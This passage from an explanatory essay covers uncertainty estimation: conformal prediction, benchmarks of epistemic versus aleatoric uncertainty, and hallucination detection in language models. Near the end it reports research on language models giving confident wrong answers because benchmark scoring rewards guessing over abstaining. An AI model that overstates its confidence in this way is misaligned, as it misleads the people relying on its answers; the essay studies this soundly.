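$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - a,$$

where $C(X)$ is the predicted set and $Y$ the correct class. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score then has an equal chance of taking any of the 100 places in the ranking (if there are no ties), so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. Nothing in this argument requires a good model. A poor one simply produces larger sets.

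The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of patients have implants, a hospital could cover 95% of the other patients and none of those with implants, and still reach 90% overall. If a new scanner changes the X-rays, the old and new cases are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Moayedikia (2026) points out in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* that a missing input has the same effect. A model calibrated on patients with both an X-ray and an MRI scan has no guarantee for a patient with only an X-ray. Moayedikia therefore computes a separate threshold for each combination of available inputs, which restores the guarantee within each group. This requires labelled cases for every combination, and four types of input already have 15 possible combinations.

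The size of a prediction set does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25. The knee model outputs (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) for an ambiguous joint of a kind it has seen thousands of times, and outputs the same for an implant. Both prediction sets contain all three classes. If the model instead outputs 0.97 for one class on the implant, the set contains only that class, which looks like a confident diagnosis. The set is computed from the class probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty that produce the same probabilities.

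Moayedikia adds an evidential output for each type of input to show where the uncertainty comes from. A missing MRI scan contributes no evidence by design, so a doctor can see that ordering one might help. If a scan is present but unfamiliar, the explanation depends on evidence the network has learned to output, so the weaknesses of evidential training apply again.

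## Testing whether the estimates measure ignorance

A hospital can check its model's diagnoses against recorded labels, but no data set records the model's epistemic uncertainty about each X-ray. Paplhám and colleagues propose measuring this by regret, the model's expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. Computing regret requires the true probability of each diagnosis, which cannot be determined from a single label. Suppose the model gives osteoarthritis a probability of 0.55 and the label is positive, so the log loss is 0.86 bits. The best possible prediction from the X-ray would have avoided all of that loss if the true probability is 1, but none of it if the true probability is 0.55.

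### Substitutes for regret

Researchers therefore usually judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how useful they are in other tasks. In out-of-distribution detection, as in the comparison of DDU with SNGP and ensembles, researchers check whether images from another source get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary test images. In active learning, the model chooses which images people label next, and researchers retrain it and record its accuracy after each round. In selective prediction, the model abstains on the images with the highest scores, and researchers measure its average loss on the rest.

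Paplhám and colleagues worked out the best score for each task, for someone who knows everything about the data:

| Task | Best possible score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How common the input is in the outside source, divided by how common it is in the training data |
| Active learning, one label at a time | The expected fall in the retrained model's average loss over all inputs |
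| Selective prediction | The model's expected loss on this input |
| Regret | That expected loss minus the best predictor's |

The score for out-of-distribution detection does not involve the model's predictions. An X-ray with an unusual black border may come from an unfamiliar source even though the model diagnoses it correctly. The score for active learning depends on how much a new label would improve predictions for other patients. The model may badly misread X-rays showing an implant that one patient in 100,000 has, but labelling one of them would hardly change its average loss.

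To show how far the scores can diverge, the researchers built a problem with one input and a known curve. In one region the curve oscillates quickly with little noise, another has almost no training data, and a third has very noisy outcomes. They rejected the 20% of inputs that each score ranked highest. Selective prediction rejected the noisy region, the regret score rejected places where the fitted curve was wrong, and out-of-distribution detection rejected the region with few data. Only 26% of the inputs rejected by either selective prediction or the regret score were rejected by both. Selective prediction had at most 1% in common with any other task.

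### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

For real images, Paplhám and colleagues used data sets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of those labels as the true distribution. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Eight smaller collections cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with many people's guesses of the pictured person's age.

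If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat and the rest call it a dog, the reference probability of "cat" is 0.9. A model that outputs 0.55 has a regret of 0.42 bits under log loss. Under 0/1 loss, which counts only whether the top class is right, its regret is zero because it still ranks "cat" first.

The researchers tested how well each method's epistemic score ranks the images by regret. They sorted the images from least to most uncertain, calculated the average regret of the accepted images at every possible cut-off, and averaged the results. They rescaled this number so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. Selective prediction is scored the same way, with loss in place of regret.

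The table shows nine of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, with each method's rank among all fourteen in brackets. The outside images come from CIFAR-100, and the active-learning figure is average accuracy over nine rounds of labelling. Brier loss is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome.

| Method | Outside images, AUC | Active learning | Selective prediction, log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss |
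|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.495 (7) | 0.478 (8) | 0.163 (4) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.673 (13) | 0.479 (5) | 0.438 (5) | 0.168 (5) |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.872 (4) | 0.775 (8) | 0.506 (8) | 0.476 (7) | 0.186 (6) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.058 (1) | 0.153 (1) | 0.264 (13) |
| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.708 (12) | 0.602 (13) | 0.576 (13) | 0.241 (12) |
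| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.834 (8) | 0.786 (5) | 0.573 (10) | 0.540 (10) | 0.214 (8) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.288 (2) | 0.246 (2) | 0.145 (1) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.731 (10) | 0.481 (6) | 0.370 (3) | 0.238 (11) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.725 (11) | 1.716 (14) | 1.858 (14) | 1.820 (14) |

DDU ranked second at detecting outside images but second to last in active learning. Its density score had worked well for choosing which handwritten digits to label in the earlier experiment, but nearly all of those digits were ambiguous. The evidential network ranked first on regret under log loss and thirteenth under Brier loss. SNGP ranked third on regret under log loss but twelfth at detecting outside images.

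Random variation in training explains little of this disagreement. When the researchers repeated the regret test with different random seeds, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93. The regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with both the ranking for CIFAR-100 images and the ranking for active learning, and 0.04 with the ranking for more distant outside images. On the smaller collections with stable rankings, the median correlation was 0.21 for outside images and −0.06 for active learning. Age estimation was a partial exception, with correlations of 0.64 for near outside images and 0.47 for distant ones.

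The evidential network's first place reflects only the quality of its order, because rescaling removes the size of the regret. Before rescaling, it had the worst regret of all fourteen, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. A hospital that chose it for its order would get a model with much larger avoidable errors.

Results also depend on which outside images the researchers choose. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used ImageNet photographs with mild distortions such as blur, and DDU performed worst, with an AUC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method, which also measures how far an image's features lie from the training data, performed best. However, the researchers had trained it to detect distortions of this strength, and its advantage disappeared when they made the distortions one step stronger.

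### Why active learning is a poor test of regret

The repeated labels allowed Paplhám and colleagues to choose images for labelling by their true regret, which is normally impossible. If active learning were a valid test of regret estimates, choosing by true regret should have worked very well. On the smaller collections, it did about as well as random choice when the model trained on the full distribution of labels, and worse than random choice on six of seven collections when the model trained on one label per image. Standard scores from the same network, such as entropy, did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. For age estimation, true regret beat random choice, but for most methods the model's own scores did better still when it trained on the full distributions.

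Part of the explanation is that accuracy in active learning depends more on a good model than on good uncertainty estimates. Across 31 ways of choosing images for the same network on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy was associated with lower average regret in the retrained models (rank correlation 0.76 under log loss). Accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well the uncertainty scores ranked that regret (0.17).

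Selective prediction was a much better substitute. Its ranking of the methods correlated with the regret ranking at 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, 0.92 on age estimation and a median of 0.81 on the smaller collections. A hospital with one label per X-ray can run this test. But the agreement depends on avoidable errors making up much of the loss, as on CIFAR-10H, where regret was 69% of it. On one collection of tree images, regret was only 23% of the loss for models trained on the full label distributions, and the correlation fell to 0.25.

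### The best rule for abstaining

Selective prediction and regret are the two ends of a range of tasks. Suppose a hospital wants its model to handle as many X-rays as possible, while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on those X-rays below fixed limits. Let $A$ be an X-ray's true aleatoric uncertainty, the loss that even the best predictor would expect, and let $E$ be the regret. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts the X-ray when

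$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda\,E \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $\lambda$ and the threshold $\tau$ depend on the limits. The same form of rule is best when the hospital fixes the share of X-rays to accept and minimises the loss or the regret. The theorem assumes that average loss and regret are finite and that ties in the combined score have probability zero.

The proof puts a price on each limit. Let each unit of loss cost $\nu_r$ and each unit of regret cost $\nu_\gamma$. The model's loss on an X-ray is $A + E$, so accepting it costs

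$$\nu_r (A + E) + \nu_\gamma E = \nu_r A + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma) E.$$

The best rule accepts the X-rays for which this penalty is low enough. Dividing both weights by their sum gives regret a weight of $\lambda = (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)/(2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)$, which is 1/2 if only loss is penalized and 1 if only regret is. Regret never gets less weight than aleatoric uncertainty, because regret is also part of the loss.

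Two inputs show what difference $\lambda$ makes:

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Score at $\lambda = 1/2$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| Input B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.30 |

Selective prediction, with $\lambda = 1/2$, rejects A first because A's total loss is 0.45 and B's is 0.35. The regret task, with $\lambda = 1$, rejects B first. The order changes at $\lambda = 7/12$, or about 0.58, where the penalty on regret is only 0.4 times the penalty on loss.

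Input A could be the borderline joint and input B could be the implant. If rejected X-rays go to a radiologist who knows implants well, she can remove up to 0.30 of the expected loss on B but only 0.05 on A, so the hospital should send her B. If a rejected patient gets an MRI scan that settles the diagnosis, the hospital should reject A, because that avoids the larger loss.

### Whether the two scores are really separate

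To apply the rule with $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1, a hospital needs separate estimates of $A$ and $E$. Current methods do not seem to provide them. Mucsányi and colleagues found that learned aleatoric and epistemic scores were highly correlated, with correlations as high as 0.99 on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

The researchers expected some correlation because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the models' epistemic uncertainty about them is also higher. They estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most by comparing the disagreement among human annotators with an estimate of the models' epistemic uncertainty. The Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.15. The researchers therefore attribute the high correlations to a failure of the formulas that split the uncertainty.

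Paplhám and colleagues replied by measuring the correlation between the true quantities. It was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H under log loss, so a learned correlation of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 could be close to correct. The answer again depends on the loss, because the true correlation under 0/1 loss was only 0.22. The researchers did not test ImageNet, so the question remains open for that dataset.

A fairer test uses data on which the true quantities differ. The benchmark has two good examples, one of pig images and one of tree images, where the correlations between the true quantities were −0.16 and 0.15 for models trained on the full label distributions. The researchers measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between the share of images accepted, loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. Even with the best weighted sum of a method's two scores, the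 median shortfall was 0.40 for pigs and 0.28 for trees. Using both scores instead of the better single one typically reduced the shortfall by only 4% for pigs and 9% for trees.

I think Mucsányi and colleagues were right that current methods hardly separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although correlation alone was weak evidence for it.

### Errors that end up in the aleatoric score

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show one way in which the split goes wrong. They generated data from a curve with known noise:

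$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = x^4$$

For $x$ below 0.4, the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise, so a good method should give high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. For larger $x$, the curve is smooth and the noise is large, so the reverse should hold.

They trained a deep ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. Regularisation, which discourages complicated functions, kept the members from following the oscillations on the left. The ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty there and underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

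This happens because each member learns to predict the size of its typical errors, whatever causes them. Its variance therefore approaches the average squared error, which is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\bigl(f(x) - \mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{error in the mean}}$$

for a true curve $f$ and a predicted mean $\mu$. At $x = 0.1$, the noise variance is 0.0001 and the curve is at about −0.93. Suppose every member predicts 0 there. Each member should then learn a variance of about 0.86. The members agree with one another, so the ensemble reports an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.86 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, when nearly all of the error is avoidable. An engineer who trusted the split would conclude that a better model could not help.

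More flexible networks do not necessarily solve this. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish the error that arises when a model class cannot represent the truth from the error caused by limited data and regularisation. A large network can make the first error negligible, but any network trained on finite data needs some regularisation, so some of the second error remains.

Estimates of variance are also incomplete. Predictions vary with both the random choices made in training and the particular data set, but members of a deep ensemble usually share the same data, so their disagreement mainly reflects the random choices. Regret measured against repeated labels includes all of these errors, so it is a more demanding test than comparing the members with one another.

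### Calibrating the spread

Repeated labels are expensive, so a test of epistemic uncertainty that works with single labels would be valuable. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes one called epistemic calibration, for yes-or-no questions. Let $\Pi(X)$ be the distribution over probabilities that a model gives for input $X$, for example the predictions of an ensemble's members. The model is epistemically calibrated if, for every such distribution $\Psi$,

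$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \Pi(X) = \Psi\bigr) = \text{the mean of } \Psi.$$

Ordinary calibration requires the average prediction to match the rate of positives among all inputs with that average. Epistemic calibration also requires a match within each group of those inputs that share the same spread. Suppose two members both output 0.6 for 100 X-rays, while for another 100 one outputs 0.4 and the other 0.8. If 70 of the first group and 50 of the second are positive, the average prediction of 0.6 matches the overall rate but not the rate in either group.

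An equivalent condition is that the variance of the members' predictions equals their average squared distance from $r$, the observed frequency in the group. The average squared distance is the variance plus $(r - \text{mean})^2$, so the two are equal only if the mean prediction equals $r$. If the predictions are 0.4 and 0.8 and half the X-rays are positive, the variance is 0.04 and the average squared distance is 0.05. The calibration error is the difference between these two quantities, averaged over groups.

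Hoarau tested several methods on CIFAR-10 by turning it into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not". Random forests, which average many decision trees, had errors of about 0.04. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation had errors of about 0.01 or less, as did DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. Bayesian logistic regression had errors that rounded to zero on nine tasks but an error of 0.24 on trucks. It had been almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited its straight decision boundary.

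Measuring the error requires grouping inputs for which each member gives similar predictions, which is hard for a forest of 100 trees. Coarse groups can create an error where there is none. Suppose one tree outputs 0.2 and 0.8 for two X-rays, another outputs 0.8 and 0.2, and one X-ray is positive. Each X-ray has a variance of 0.09, but both trees average 0.5 within the group, so the measured error is 0.09 even though the mean is right. This may explain some of the random forest's poor result.

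A more basic limit is that a model can satisfy the definition even when its estimates miss its ignorance. In the earlier example of a hospital where half the X-rays show obvious disease and half show healthy joints, a model that always outputs 0.5 with no spread is perfectly epistemically calibrated, but its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. Paired labels would reveal its ignorance.

Hoarau proves the related result that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. A hospital can therefore use the test to find groups of X-rays for which the model's mean is wrong, but passing the test does not show that the spread measures the model's ignorance.

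### What to specify before choosing a method

A designer first has to state what the hospital will do with a high uncertainty score. If the score triggers a warning that an X-ray comes from an unfamiliar scanner, the designer should test out-of-distribution detection on X-rays from other scanners, not on unrelated photographs. If the hospital uses the score to choose which X-rays to label next, the designer should compare methods by retraining the model on the X-rays each method selects. If the model abstains when the score is high, the designer has to say what happens to the rejected cases, since this determines how much weight to give regret.

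The loss should be chosen with the same care, since regret rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 on CIFAR-10H. If the hospital acts only on the most likely diagnosis, 0/1 loss may be enough. If doctors combine the probability with other test results, log or Brier loss is more suitable.

A designer measuring regret also has to decide whose labels to treat as the truth. If fifty people split evenly, their estimate of the true probability has a standard error of 0.07. With ten people, the standard error is 0.16, so even a perfect model would appear to have some regret. Mucsányi and colleagues tested aleatoric scores against annotator disagreement and found rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods. They could not say how close these correlations were to the best achievable, partly because many images have tied values.

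More annotators reduce this noise but do not correct mistakes they all make. If every radiologist misses the same faint fracture, the reference puts the probability of a fracture at zero, and a model that detects it gets a high regret. In APPA-REAL, the reference is the age a person appears to be to others, which may differ from their real age.

CIFAR-10H also contains only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so low regret on it does not show how a method would handle an X-ray with an implant. To test that, the hospital would need to keep some X-rays that show implants out of the training data and have several radiologists label them.

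## Epistemic uncertainty in language models

The benchmarks in the last section used fixed lists of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. But a language model can answer a question, such as which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, with any string of words. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers count as the same before they can measure how uncertain the model is.

### Why token probabilities are a poor guide

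A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_i$ is token $i$ and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it. This number shrinks with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12, and forty give 0.015. Averaging the logarithms instead of adding them gives 0.9 in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

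A language model can split an answer's probability among several wordings. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 25% of the time. The entropy over these wordings is 1.56 bits, even though the model always names the same city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as confusing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

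Some questions have several right answers. A model asked for a symptom of osteoarthritis might alternate between pain and stiffness and be right every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that such questions raised the uncertainty scores of correct answers from Gemma-3-12b, an open model, which made them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. "How long does a knee replacement last?" could refer to the operation or the implant. A model that always assumes the implant gives consistent answers and gets a low uncertainty score, even if the patient meant the operation.

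### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure entropy over meanings instead of wordings.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If each implies the other, given the question, put them together. Otherwise start a new group. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges what implies what.
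3. Estimate each group's probability $p_c$ by adding up the probabilities of its answers or, if these are unavailable, by counting the answers.
4. Compute the entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$.

Sotorasib targets a mutant form of the protein KRAS known as G12C. Suppose eight of ten answers name G12C in various wordings, one names the mutant G12D and one names a different protein. The semantic entropy is

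$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

If all ten wordings differ, counting them separately gives an entropy of $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, whether or not the answers all name G12C. If they do, the semantic entropy is 0.

Grouping sampled answers by meaning can separate answers that agree. In one published example, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method groups answers only if each implies the other, and the year does not imply the full date, so it separated them and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. Sampling can also miss meanings, since one with a probability of 5% is absent from ten samples about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that nobody knows a model's true distribution over meanings,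 so there is no correct value to compare the estimate with.

Farquhar and colleagues originally tested semantic entropy with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, it had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. AUC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. They also applied the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy again beat the alternatives they tried, though on only 150 claims about 21 people.

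Later evaluations have been less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over its question-answering sets, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. A score based on the token probabilities of a single answer did better on every model, with 0.67 to 0.76. These results aren't directly comparable with the original tests of semantic entropy, because Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions.

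Newer models also write longer answers, which *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) identifies as one reason semantic entropy is less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because two long answers rarely imply each other in full. Nearly every answer then forms its own group, and the entropy is high whether or not the main point is right.

### The same wrong answer every time

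If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method does not cover such errors. They designed it for "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. (The word has no settled meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for almost the reverse, a question that the model gets wrong in every rewording.)

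Language models often give the same wrong answer when asked a question several times. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some data sets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, where 0.5 is chance. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, which models tend to learn from human text and repeat with confidence.

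In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the sampled answers varied in meaning. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because the samples also vary a little for some right answers. For example, if all the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones have an entropy of 0, the other 10% of right answers have higher entropy than any wrong one, and the AUC is 0.45.

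This may also explain part of the gap between the old results and the new ones. If half the errors in a data set vary, with an AUC of 0.90, and half repeat (self-consistent errors), with an AUC of 0.45, the overall AUC is about 0.68. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so they could not check this in frontier models.

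### Asking the model, or reading its internal activity

The alternative that needs the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is, which requires only its text output and works with any commercial chatbot. In the tests by Li and colleagues, stated confidence generally performed worse than comparing several samples, and its performance depended heavily on the model and the task. It may have an advantage on ambiguous questions, since *Why Don't You Know?* found that some models expressed doubt about these even when their repeated answers agreed.

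A related method prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is true, often showing it other sampled answers as well, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. This requires access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that the method seemed to improve with model size and suggested that it might catch up with semantic entropy. On Li and colleagues' question-answering datasets, a version of it was ahead on all four models.

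A developer with access to a network's internals can train a probe to predict whether a new answer is right, using the hidden activity behind answers already marked right or wrong. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a whole language model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. A probe can find information that the network does not use, but this matters less when the user only wants a warning that an answer may be wrong than when the user wants to explain the answer.

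The table shows the range of AUCs across the models and data sets in each test. The first column of figures comes from Li and colleagues, and the other two come from Tan and colleagues.

| Method | All errors, question answering | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
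| Probability of "true" | 0.68–0.77 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on hidden activity | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The probes look best partly because they were trained and tested on questions from the same data sets. When Tan and colleagues trained them on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, the AUC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. In the 2024 experiments, a simple probe did worse than semantic entropy overall, and its performance fell further on unfamiliar questions. A hospital would most need warnings about answers on rare drugs, but it could not assume that a probe trained on questions about common drugs would work for them.

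Results also vary by task. The same type of probe had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 at detecting faulty calls to software tools, but only 0.57 to 0.67 at detecting unfaithful summaries.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden activity on a single answer, without needing answers marked for correctness. Once trained, the probe doesn't require sampling multiple answers. However, its training target is 0 whenever the sampled answers all agree, even if they are wrong, so it isn't trained to flag those errors.

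A second language model can catch some self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activity, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. The AUC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. Larger second models helped more but require more compute. The two models would still agree on a wrong answer if both had learned the same popular misconception.

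### Ensembles of small adapters

Training five complete language models to compare their answers would be too expensive for almost anyone. A developer can instead freeze one model and train several adapters, which are small additions to its weights. A common type replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

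The adapters then take the place of the separate networks in a deep ensemble. This requires access to the weights, a training set and one run of the model per adapter for each question. (The evidential conversion by Chun and colleagues also leaves the pretrained model frozen but needs only one run of it.)

The adapters' disagreement mostly reflects questions that the fine-tuning data did not settle. The adapters all share what the frozen model learned in its original training, including its misconceptions. I expect such an ensemble to be more useful for a narrow task with its own training data, such as coding diagnoses from clinical notes, than for checking general facts.

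### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and semantic entropy seems to me to mix the two. *Semantic Energy* argues that semantic entropy captures only the aleatoric part, because it measures the randomness in one model's output. When uncertainty is split using an ensemble, the entropy of a single member does count as aleatoric. But a model whose training data rarely included a person's birthday may give a different date each time, and that variation comes from missing knowledge.

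Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate them in 2024, which is to show the model one of its earlier answers and ask again. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer code. The software samples several answers, adds one to the prompt, samples again, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the mutual information between the first answer $a$ and the second answer $b$:

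$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a)\,p(b \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}$$

Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two options on each of these questions:

| Question | Chance that the second answer repeats the first | Semantic entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a symptom of osteoarthritis | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In what year did a small clinic open? | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

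Adding "pain" to the prompt does not change the model's answers to the first question, because it has learned that pain and stiffness are both right. It has so little information about the clinic that adding a date changes its answers to the second. The method resembles having the two radiologists label the same X-ray, except that the second answer is not an independent observation, because it comes from the same model. The method can therefore detect missing information only when it makes the model's answers easy to change.

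The prompt also matters, because a model that interprets the second request as asking for a different symptom will usually avoid repeating the first. A 10% chance of repeating it gives the same 0.53 bits of mutual information as a 90% chance, so the measure would show high epistemic uncertainty about symptoms the model has learned well. If every answer has the same meaning, the mutual information is 0, even if that answer is wrong.

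### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Even a model whose internal activity reveals its uncertainty may not say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces this to two stages of development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

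$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the largest number of valid responses to any question, $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and $\delta$ is 0, the model must produce errors at least 19% of the time.

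Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text badly and have a large $\delta$. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

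These bounds apply only to the pretrained model. Developers could later train it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

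Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the result for two levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at $p = 0.6$ | Expected score at $p = 0.8$ |
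|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. The paper calls this behavioural calibration and leaves open whether existing models have it.

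The argument about scoring is arithmetically sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains, because the paper includes no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and hallucinations fell. In OpenAI's 2023 results, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which is consistent with later training having some effect. A penalty also works only if the model can estimate $p$, since a model that is 95% sure of a misconception will still answer at a threshold of 0.9.

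### Reading abstention figures

In 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results show how much the scoring matters.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average score, penalty of 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |

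On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, so the figures illustrate the incentive but do not show how often current models abstain. The detector tests by Li and colleagues do not show this either, because they used much smaller open models and excluded abstentions from the scores.

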